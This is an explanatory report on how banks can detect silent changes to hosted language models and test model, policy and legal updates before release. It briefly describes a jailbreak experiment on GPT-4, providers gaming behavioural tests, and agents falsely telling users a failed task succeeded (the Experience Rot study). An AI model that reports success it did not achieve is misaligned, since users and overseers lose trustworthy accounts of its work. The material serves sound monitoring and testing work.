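*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

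Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the study's first version, objected that a model's capability differs from its behaviour on a particular prompt. For example, the June version had started to wrap its programs in formatting marks, so the automatic grader could not run them. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in a revised version of the study, 52% of the March version's programs were correct, compared with 70% of the June version's.

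The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret. The first version of the study tested only primes. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 labelled almost every number prime, while the June version labelled almost every number composite. The revised study used 500 of each kind and still found a large fall in accuracy. Both findings can be right, because the critics left out composite numbers with a factor below 30, and about 95% of composite numbers in that range have one. The March version could apparently identify easy cases, such as even numbers, and guessed the rest. The June version had also stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt included an instruction to do so, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version may still have had the ability to identify primes even though the old prompt no longer brought it out.

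A bank has to account for changes that affect only a model's behaviour, because the software around the model may depend on a particular output format. In one task, the March version of GPT-4 sometimes produced the right answer in a format that the surrounding software could not read. Only 1.2% of its final answers matched the correct ones, compared with 37.8% for the June version.

Average scores also hid many changes in individual answers. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some answers change even without an update, so Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

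OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as different versions, so the study could not show whether a model changes while its name stays the same. Detecting such changes requires frequent tests, which are expensive if each one is a full benchmark. One public project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### One token an hour

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost by requesting only one token of output. Some providers return the token with the *log probabilities* (the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned) of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

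These numbers carry much more information than the chosen word. In the earlier example, "cannot" has a score of 2 and "can" a score of 0, so the model gives "cannot" a probability of 88.1%. If an update lowers the score for "cannot" to 1.9, its probability falls to 87.0%. Someone who saw only the words would need roughly 14,000 replies from each version to detect the difference reliably. Someone who saw the log probability could detect its move from −0.127 to −0.139 with one reply from each version, if nothing else affected it.

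Rounding on a busy server can change a token's log probability even when the model stays the same, so Chauvin and colleagues compare averages. They collect several responses from each of two periods, average the log probability of each token within each period, and measure how far apart the averages are. Then they shuffle the responses between the two groups many times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the original groups, the model has probably changed.

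The prompt can be almost anything, because retraining or compressing a model usually changes most of its parameters, which affects its output even on unrelated subjects. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, send only the letter "x".

In a trial on 290 altered copies of five small models, a test using log probabilities had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. A multiple-choice algebra test had an AUC of 0.878, and a comparison of longer replies had an AUC of 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the longer replies.

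Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 *endpoints*, each a particular model at a particular provider, for over four months. They queried ten providers every hour and found 37 suspected changes at seven of them, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No independent record existed to confirm these changes, so they counted one only when the difference between one day's responses and the next rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

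Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most endpoints served such models, but that explains only part of the result. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mainly offered closed models, had about 0.27 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 1.1 at the other seven providers. An open-weight model's published files may stay the same, but each host chooses the software, the hardware and how much to compress the model. A bank that rents an open-weight model therefore cannot assume it will behave the same way all year.

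Chauvin and colleagues monitored OpenAI's 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, and their method detected no changes. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every 28 months. The result covers only changes large enough to cross the method's threshold.

### Why customers may not notice a change

Some changes the method detects are trivial. At Chutes, one of the hosts, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change in how the software converted the model's output into text.

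Even a real shift in the model's scores matters only if it affects decisions. Suppose a bank's model decides whether to refuse a late loan cancellation by choosing between two tokens, and an update narrows the gap between their scores by 0.1. Wrong approvals would rise from about 45 to 50 in a million if the gap was 10, but from about 119,000 to 130,000 in a million if it was 2. The bank cannot determine the size of this gap from the log probabilities after the letter "x".

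The method can also miss changes that customers would notice. A provider could make replies shorter without changing their first token, or add a filter that acts only when someone mentions debt. A gradual change over several weeks might never produce a large difference between one day and the next. The bank therefore still needs its own test cases when there is no alarm, and an alarm is a reason to rerun them.

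Many providers do not return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the model's most likely output.

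A low temperature makes these prompts extremely sensitive to small model updates. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If an update then raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability becomes 50.2% at temperature 1, 73% at 0.01 and over 99.99% at 0.001, by the temperature formula given earlier. If one token already scores clearly higher, however, lowering the temperature hides the update, because the model picks the same token before and after it.

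Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but the rounding described earlier makes them common enough to find. B3IT finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer.

It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check requires only three answers per input. If nothing has changed, the three answers to a tied input will all match one time in four by chance, but this will happen on all five inputs only about once in a thousand checks. If an update has broken the ties, the three answers will match on all five inputs in nearly every check.

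In tests on altered copies of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The closest alternative method that also used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67.

A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still give more false alarms than correct ones. If 1% of daily checks gave a false alarm, a bank would get nearly four a year for each model, which may be more than the number of real changes. In their live test, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

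They checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight such changes. Public records confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the host Together AI had begun redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who did not read the company's changelog could have kept requesting the old model without knowing that the responses came from another one.

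B3IT does not work on every endpoint. In a separate search, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on at most 78% of 131 endpoints. They could not use B3IT on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because they could not see the first token the model produced. B3IT is probably also unsuitable for GPT-6 Astra, because developers cannot set its temperature.

### When a name keeps its meaning

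A bank that approves a model needs to know whether its approval still applies to what the provider runs under the model's name. The bank needs this name to have what Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) call *referential stability* in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, meaning that it keeps pointing to the same configuration.

In their notation, *i* is a name, *C* is a set of circumstances, and *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that someone reaches by using the name in circumstance *c*. The name is stable over *C* if there is a single configuration *s* such that

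*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*.

A model name can be stable across some circumstances, such as the days of a year, regions or hosts, and unstable across others. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. A test result from one service may therefore not hold for the other, even if neither changes.

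If a hosted model can change while keeping its name, even a sound approval loses its value, because nobody can establish which configuration it covered. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively agreeable but left its name unchanged.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether OpenAI's system fingerprint, a code meant to help developers notice changes, could provide this stability. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent 11,600 requests to each of six model names, for a total of 69,600 observations. They kept the prompt, account, seed and other settings the same, with the temperature at 0.

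| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 (pinned) | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 (pinned) | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 (pinned) | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 (pinned) | 77 | 14.8% |

They conclude that none of the six model names was stable enough, including the four pinned versions. A bank that treated every new fingerprint as a change would have raised 37 alarms over two months for the most stable name and more than 100 for several others. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface does not return it.

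### Whether a new fingerprint means new behaviour

These data show that the fingerprint is a poor reference, but not that the pinned models behaved differently. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, and they did not compare the replies that came with different fingerprints. OpenAI does not explain exactly what the fingerprint covers, so a new one might reflect a new model, a new software version or a different group of servers.

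The log-probability measurements suggest that many of the differences were harmless. Chauvin and colleagues monitored `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` from June to December 2025 and detected no change. Ristea and Mavroudis found 129 fingerprints for the same pinned name in spring 2026. The periods do not overlap, so the comparison is indirect.

Both results could also hold if OpenAI's servers differed slightly from one another. Log-probability tracking compares daily averages. If a server that behaved a little differently always handled 10% of requests, every day's average would include its results, and the method would detect no change. A customer whose request reached that server could still get a different answer.

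Differences between servers can be serious. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's replies worse for weeks before anyone noticed. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

To settle the matter, someone would have to group replies by fingerprint and test whether decisions differ between groups more than chance would explain. A bank whose old logs include the fingerprint could try this. But with more than 100 fingerprints, most groups would be too small to reveal a rare violation.

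### What each remedy can prove

A bank worried about unannounced changes to a hosted model can protect itself in several ways, which differ in what they prove and whom they protect against.

| Remedy | What it proves | Whom it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Provider notices | What the provider said it changed, and when | Nobody who hides a change or is unaware of it |
| Contract terms | What the provider promised | A provider that breaks its promise, if the bank can show that it did |
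| Behavioural fingerprints | That answers to test prompts have probably shifted | A careless provider, or a dishonest one that cannot recognise the tests |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and model the machine loaded | A provider that hides a change, if the chip maker's security holds |
| Cryptographic proof of a reply | That most of the computation matched a published commitment | A dishonest provider, without relying on the chip maker |
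| In-house hosting | Which files the bank installed | Outside providers, but not the bank's own staff |

Notices are the easiest remedy, but they are incomplete. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents of nine model providers. Eight published a changelog, but fewer than half recorded changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Five documented names that customers could pin. At DeepSeek, the name `deepseek-chat` referred to ten successive releases over 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it served was the one its safety report described. One person did the scoring and another checked the evidence, so a few scores may be debatable, but a scoring error is unlikely to explain the lack of verification at all nine providers.

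The host Replicate goes further by identifying each version with a hash of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest way of naming versions that they found, and say it lets an evaluator check that the version has not changed. The hash specifies exactly which version the customer requested, but the customer must still trust Replicate to run it, because nothing in the reply proves that Replicate did so.

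A bank's contract can require notice before any change to a pinned version, including changes to filters, software and compression. To enforce this term, the bank must be able to detect a breach, which some providers' standard terms make harder. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Most of these clauses are aimed at competitors, but Cohere's prohibits benchmarking in general. A bank should therefore negotiate explicit permission to test the service it buys.

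### Behavioural fingerprints

A *behavioural fingerprint* is a record of how a model typically answers a fixed set of prompts. Unlike OpenAI's system fingerprint, it comes from the customer's own measurements, so the provider does not need to cooperate. B3IT is one example.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works on recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. An auditor asks a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to favour different options, so one may choose 7 far more often than another does. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each of five such prompts from a trusted source, then compares them with 50 answers to each from the suspect service.

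Miao and colleagues tested 240 substitutions, with each of 16 models standing in for each of the others. On average, the test found clear evidence of substitution in every combination. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they analysed. The method suits a bank that buys a model through a reseller and can compare it with the original maker's service. It can establish whether the maker itself has changed the model only if the bank has kept the maker's earlier answers to compare against. The test can also raise an alarm when the model is the same but a setting or hidden instruction has changed.

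In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 800 short requests for each fingerprint and repeated the measurement every few hours. In November 2025, they compared hosts of the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. They found no changes in the service run by its maker, Moonshot, but found a change in nearly every measurement at another host, DeepInfra. An institution could use such results to choose a host before signing a contract.

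A provider that recognises the test prompts can answer them with the old model and everything else with a new one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the prompts, so that others can repeat the test, and keeping the rest secret and changing them regularly. If the test detected a change in the answers to the secret prompts but not in the answers to the public ones, the bank would have reason to suspect that the provider had adapted to the test. Using both sets makes cheating harder but cannot rule it out.

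### Attestation and cryptographic proof

*Attestation* uses a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to tamper with. The system computes a hash of the software and model it has loaded, and the hardware signs a report containing the hash. A bank could compare this report with the one from the day it approved the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how an auditor could test a secret model and link the results to its hash, so that customers could later confirm, without seeing the model, that it was the one they were using.

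Attestation can expose a change that a provider is deliberately hiding and that behavioural tests might miss. The bank must still trust the chip maker's keys and security. Any change to the covered configuration, even a harmless software update, alters the report, so the bank would have to test again whether its agent's decisions had changed.

Banks cannot yet get such reports from the main model providers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI do not document using this hardware for customers' requests, and neither Amazon's Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI offers it through its model interface. The review considers the technology mature enough for providers to comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), however, calls it impractical to run a large model entirely inside protected hardware, because of memory limits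 and lost speed. *Attestable Audit* relies on Nvidia's recent graphics processors, which have their own protected mode, so memory may be becoming less of an obstacle. None of these works demonstrates the method on a leading commercial model at full scale.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a method meant to avoid trusting the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes its model, hidden instructions and sampling rule without revealing them. After each reply, the provider produces a mathematical proof that randomly chosen parts of the computation match the commitment.

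If half of a computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the faulty half is 1 in 2<sup>105</sup>. Song requires this much certainty because a dishonest provider could keep retrying the proof until the samples missed the faulty half. Even after 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, the provider's chance of success would be about 1 in 2<sup>41</sup>.

However, the default settings allow a provider to replace just under half of the tokens in every reply. These settings are enough to catch a provider that has switched to a cheaper model, but a proof could still pass if someone changed "cannot" to "can" in a bank's reply to a late borrower. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation and still would not protect individual words. Song's prototype took seven and a half minutes to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the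 argument that its fastest version reveals nothing secret is unfinished.

### Running the model in-house

A bank can avoid unannounced changes by an outside provider by running an open-weight model on machines it controls. It can record a hash of the model's files, check the hash whenever the service starts, and decide when to install a new version. No other remedy available now gives the bank direct evidence of which model it used.

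The bank must also keep the hardware and software the same, as it must for exact repeatability. Leshin and colleagues showed why by changing one thing at a time on a server they controlled. When they switched to another serving program, or compressed the model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, their monitor detected the change at the next measurement. In December 2025 it also flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. A bank's own backup machines could cause the same problem unless they match the main ones or the bank tests them as a separate configuration.

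Even when the bank hosts the model itself, one of its engineers can install an update without telling anyone, just as a provider can. The bank therefore needs the change records and approvals described earlier, and it may want to run a behavioural fingerprint against its own service as an independent check.

An institution that freezes a model also misses the provider's improvements. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues tried a well-known *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, on 100 questions that a model should not answer. The March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of them and the June version 31%. A bank that had frozen the March model would have kept that weakness until it replaced the model.

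## Testing a change before customers meet it

An institution must eventually change its agent, because policies change and providers and lawmakers set deadlines. Careful software teams introduce a change in six steps: they write a *change record*, run a *regression test* on a fixed set of cases, try the new version on copies of live traffic, release it to a few customers, release it to everyone, and keep a way to return to the old version (*rollback*). The risks at each step depend on whether the change is a new model, a revised policy document or a new law.

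### A new model version

Suppose a bank's loan assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has to move to Sonnet 5.5. The change record lists both versions, the reason for the change, the person responsible and the test results the new version must achieve. As in the FDA's pre-approved change plans, the bank should set those targets before anyone sees how the new model performs.

A record that lists only the new model may omit other changes made at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's recent models reject any temperature but the default. A bank switching to one of them may therefore have to remove its temperature setting, and it will probably adjust its instructions too. If it makes all these changes at once and the results get worse, it will not know which one to undo.

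*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a framework for the regression test that starts with a *production contract*, a set of measurable rules for the agent. The loan assistant's contract might require it never to cancel a loan after the deadline, to complete at least 98% of valid withdrawals, and to mention early repayment in every late refusal. The bank then groups its test cases by risk and scores each group separately, so that friendlier messages cannot make up for worse date calculations. A *compatibility gate* compares each score with the contract and blocks the update pending review if any score falls short.

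Chishti and colleagues tried the approach by hand, running 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models through the public web interface. Code for databases and logins stayed stable between models, but structured output often broke. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped the requested data in an extra layer. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next, which they take as a sign of a silent update. With so few runs, ordinary sampling variation could explain it equally well.

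The trial is evidence that grouped tests can find problems, but it is too small to show how many they would miss. Chishti and colleagues concede that they chose their thresholds by intuition and could not measure whether their prompts covered everything that matters.

### Moving instructions to a new model

A bank may have spent months refining its instructions for the old model. Two companies report different experiences of moving such instructions to a new one. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) describes Tursio, a search product that turns plain-English questions into database queries. Its original instructions passed 100% of tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred less, so the query for a question about "the last three months" could lose its date ordering. After the developers spelled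 out the rules, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers revise the instructions and rerun the tests until all of them pass. New cases would be better evidence that the revision works. Tursio has since built a separate set of 110 questions from customers' workloads for future migrations.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for contact-centre staff. Several candidates answered more questions correctly than the old model, with little or no change to the instructions. Rewriting the instructions automatically did not clearly help. On the company's own test questions, two automatically rewritten versions raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2.1%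 to 6.4% and 7.5%, so some of their apparent gain in accuracy came from answering less often. In a bank, the same effect could appear as fewer violations and more over-refusals.

The two experiences are compatible. Tursio's developers had tuned their instructions until the old model passed every test, so the score could only stay the same or fall. Verint was replacing a small, old model that left plenty of room for improvement.

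Verint also measured how often its model judges were wrong. Three people graded a sample of answers, and the company used their grades to correct the judges' scores. On Verint's own questions, even the best judge accepted about 38% of the wrong answers, although that estimate comes from a small sample. Verint then rejected any new model that it could not confidently show to be better than the old one, a rule that suits a regulated service.

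A bank that updates its agent and the model that judges it at the same time can no longer compare the new scores with the old ones. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the instructions fixed while successive models judged how well passages answered search queries. Under one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of all judgments from right to wrong. The paper calls this a share of the older model's correct judgments, but accuracy fell by about 21 points from 58%, which is possible only if 28.0% is a share of all judgments. The newer model therefore got almost half of the older model's correct cases wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than its predecessor, but it still got 5.7% of cases wrong that its predecessor had got right.

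### A paired comparison on 500 cases

Suppose the bank runs the same 500 test cases on both versions of its assistant.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 455 | 12 |
| **Old version fails** | 5 | 28 |

The pass rate falls from 93.4% to 92.0%. The 483 cases with the same result on both versions say nothing about which is better, so the *McNemar test* uses only the 17 that changed. If the versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to get better as to get worse, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided test asks how often 17 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5:

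*p* = 2 × Σ<sub>*k*=12</sub><sup>17</sup> C(17, *k*) / 2<sup>17</sup> = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14.

Here C(17, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 17 cases. A split this uneven would happen about 14% of the time by chance, so the test cannot distinguish a real decline from luck. It also does not show that the new version is safe, because by a standard approximation the result is compatible with anything from a 3-point fall in the pass rate to a 0.2-point gain. If the bank had required evidence that the pass rate would fall by no more than 1 point, the new version would not have qualified.

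More cases would help. With 24 new failures and 10 repairs among 1,000 cases, *p* would be about 0.02, but the bank's sample may not match the true rates this closely. If the update really breaks 2.4% of cases and repairs 1.0%, a test on 500 cases would detect the decline only about a third of the time, and the bank would need roughly 1,400 cases for an 80% chance. Adding easy cases that both versions pass hardly helps. Results are more likely to change in cases near a decision boundary, such as withdrawals on days 13, 14 and 15, although a set full of these cases no longer represents ordinary customers.

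*AgentAssay* (2026) reports a regression only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a study of how models converse with one another, excludes comparisons with fewer than 20 changed cases as too weak. That rule would exclude the bank's comparison, which has only 17.

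The McNemar test also treats each result as fixed, so it does not measure how much results vary between runs, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out. The bank can check for this variation by running the old version twice. If 15 cases give different results between those runs, most of the 17 changes in the comparison are probably noise, and the bank should run every case several times on each version.

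None of these rules suits severe failures. If one of the 12 new failures is a loan cancelled after the deadline, the bank should investigate it whatever the value of *p*. It could run that case 50 more times on each version, excluding the original failure from the count because the bank chose the case on the basis of that failure. Six late cancellations by the new version and none by the old would be good evidence of a real fault (*p* ≈ 0.03). If there are no further failures, the true failure rate on that case could still be almost 6%, by the rule of three. Code that blocks late cancellations would be more reassuring than more runs.

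Results by risk group can also reveal a decline that doesn't show in the total. If nine of the new failures and none of the repairs concern late withdrawals, all nine changes in that group are for the worse, and *p* is about 0.004. The bank has to define the groups in advance, because someone who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that looks alarming.

### From copied traffic to rollback

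In the next step, the new version receives copies of real messages while the old one continues to serve customers. The new version must not reach the real accounts, or both versions might cancel the same loan. A simulated tool can return a plausible result instead. The comparison becomes less useful as a conversation goes on. If the old version asks for a contract number and the new one asks for a date, the customer's next message answers only the old version's question.

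A bank can then release the new version to 1% of customers. If it receives 5,000 late withdrawal requests a year, a two-week trial at that level would include about two of them. Such a trial is good at catching crashes, slow replies and common mistakes, but not rare violations. The bank should assign versions by customer instead of by conversation, so that someone who opens a second chat doesn't get a different version.

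Full release can expose limits that a small trial never reached, such as the provider's cap on requests per minute. If something goes wrong, rollback restores the old configuration but does not undo what the new one did to accounts. Staff have to find and correct each wrongly cancelled loan. Rollback also requires the old model to be available. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, so a bank that switched from it on 25 November would have had five days to go back.

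### A revised policy document

Suppose the bank discovers that its manual omits the exception for borrowers whose papers arrive late, and adds it. The change record should include the old and new text, the date the new text takes effect, who approved it, and every place that holds a copy of the rule. The search index, a summary in the instructions and the code that checks deadlines may all contain the old rule.

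The approval step can keep an agent applying an outdated rule. At the lender that Guda and colleagues describe, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. The new policy entered the agent's document system, but the agent continued to demand the check until a person signed the policy off. Auditors classed this as a control gap and a possible consumer-protection problem, because customers faced a check that the current policy no longer required. The remedy is to mark a policy as withdrawn as soon as compliance retires it, and to send affected cases to staff until the new text is approved.

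The regression test also has to change, because some of the old expected answers are now wrong. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) sorts test cases by whether the rule is new, changed or unchanged. This shows whether an agent has failed to learn the new rule or has stopped following an old one correctly. Staff should check the expected answers too. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that the known errors in τ-bench include official answers that contradict the written policy. When an agent fails such a test, the answer key may be wrong, or the manual may not yet reflect what the institution wants.

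In Devanathan and colleagues' experiment, coding agents built customer-support agents from company documents, then updated them as the policies changed in five waves. A simulated airline had more than 10,000 documents and chats, many of them outdated or irrelevant. For agents that searched the raw documents, pass rates were 11 to 13 percentage points lower on changed rules than on new ones. For agents that used compiled notes, instructions or a knowledge graph, the gap was 3 to 7 points. Compiling rewrites the old rule, whereas a folder of raw documents usually keeps both versions.

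One outdated copy did little harm, but agents that had every rule they needed went from resolving about seven in ten airline cases to about one in three once six or more old versions had accumulated. The cases with the most old versions may also have been harder for other reasons, and Devanathan and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their results are still a good reason to remove superseded text from what the agent can search and keep it in an archive for auditors.

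Removing a rule without replacing it can also cause errors. In another test, Devanathan and colleagues deleted the clause that named the team responsible for a type of request. The correct response was to leave the field alone or hand over the case. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every time by sending customers to a team mentioned only in a note marked as no longer applicable.

Labeling outdated text helps if the agent has to keep it. *Knowing the Store* (2026) marked outdated lines in an agent's stored notes as superseded or retracted. In one set of 74 answers, the number that repeated outdated information fell from 11 to 2.

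An agent's memory of earlier tasks may also preserve old habits. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models and tools that changed without warning. In one task, a calendar service renamed the field for participants from `attendees` to `guests`. An agent that had used the old name used it again, even though the tool definition it was given listed the new one. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and created a meeting with no participants. With complete documentation, agents without earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of such tasks, compared with 26% to 49% for agents with outdated experience. In 347 of 348 failures, the agent told the user it had done the job.

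Telling the agent about the change barely helped. Making it check the result after each action worked, but took more than twice as many model calls. Most of the models tested were smaller ones, and stronger models may adapt better. A bank can reduce the risk more cheaply by making its tools reject unknown fields, clearing stored examples when a tool or rule changes, and letting open conversations finish on the old version where the old rule still applies.

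Copied traffic is useful for testing a policy change because the bank can predict where the two versions should differ. After the bank adds the exception to the manual, the versions should make different decisions only for customers whose papers arrived late. Any other difference is a side effect to investigate.

A limited release, by contrast, may be unfair. If the exception reflects a legal right, the bank cannot give it to 1% of customers and refuse it to the rest. It should correct the rule for everyone at once and have staff handle affected cases until the new version is ready. Rollback poses a similar problem, because restoring the old manual would bring back the wrongful refusals. The bank therefore needs a corrected manual or a human service to fall back on.

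### A law that changes at midnight

The new Consumer Credit Directive mostly leaves loans made before 20 November 2026 under the old rules, so the change record has to show which contracts each version covers, as well as when the new text takes effect.

The bank has to control the assistant's clock during the regression test. The test needs loans signed on 19, 20 and 21 November, questions about each loan before and after the change, and conversations that run past midnight. If every test case used today's date, the set would pass in October and fail in November. The benchmark by Devanathan and colleagues also moves a simulated clock forward to test rules that take effect on a particular day.

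Copied traffic cannot test the new rules in advance because no customer has a contract under them yet. The bank can change the dates in copied cases, but these may not include questions that customers ask only once the law is in force. A limited release cannot test the rules in advance either, because the law applies to every new contract at the same moment. In October, the bank can gradually release the new configuration with the new rules switched off. This tests everything except the rules, and customers should notice no difference.

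At midnight the switch turns on the new rules for everyone. The most likely faults are simple ones, such as a server set to the wrong time zone or a saved copy of yesterday's instructions. The new law applies from midnight even if the bank rolls back its software, so the rollback plan should keep the new rules active and send affected requests to staff. Restoring the whole October configuration would fix the software fault but put the bank in breach of the law.

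### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes a standard document for making a claim about one deployed agent. The aim is to make explicit which configuration a test result covers, and for how long. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and the project comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

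The claim has four parts: how independently the agent acts, where it works, what it may and may not do, and which controls limit it. A Profile for the loan assistant might state that it works reliably without approval for each action, and only on consumer-loan servicing. It might allow the assistant to read accounts, write to customers and cancel loans within the withdrawal period, but not to grant credit. The controls would include the deadline check and a complete action log. The Profile also sets minimum results, called floors, so that a high average cannot make up for a critical failure.

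Each Profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it, such as a new area of work, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, or a change to the model or harness that could alter tested behaviour. The two example Profiles in the draft last one month at most. A Profile can be based on the institution's own documents (Level 1), its own tests (Level 2), or tests by an independent assessor (Level 3).

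If the bank moved the loan assistant to Sonnet 5.5, the Profile would be void until the bank retested the assistant. The manual's new exception might need only a partial retest, but the draft doesn't specify which changes need a full evaluation. That is a large gap for a bank that edits documents every week. The list is also of little use when the provider makes an unannounced change, because nobody would know that the Profile had lapsed.

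Hsu and colleagues concede several other weaknesses. A Profile describes an agent at one moment, but agents keep changing, and test environments leave out some of the complexity of live service. Institutions have an incentive to describe their agents favourably, and at the first two levels they assess themselves. It is also hard to measure whether a person who approves actions reads them properly. If many agents share a platform and the platform's Profile is wrong, all the agents' Profiles fail too. Fairness, explainability and consumer compliance are outside the Profile's scope, so a valid Profile would not show that the assistant treats similar customers alike. The Profile is still a proposal, and the planned trials at financial institutions would have to show whether it is worth the cost.

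### Retirement dates and sudden withdrawals

Providers set the timetable for many model changes. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. It announced the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, and Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service set their own dates, and Anthropic tells customers of cloud platforms not to rely on an e-mail from it. The hosting company DigitalOcean gives only 14 days' notice, although it may adjust this for other providers' models.

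Tripathi and colleagues had a year to move off GPT-4-32k, but three months to move off its successor. Casey and colleagues report that Verint, which has more than a dozen products that use language models, faces a round of model retirements about every 12 months. If a bank needs three weeks for testing, two for a limited release and two more in which it can still switch back to the old model, a 60-day notice leaves it about 11 days to spare.

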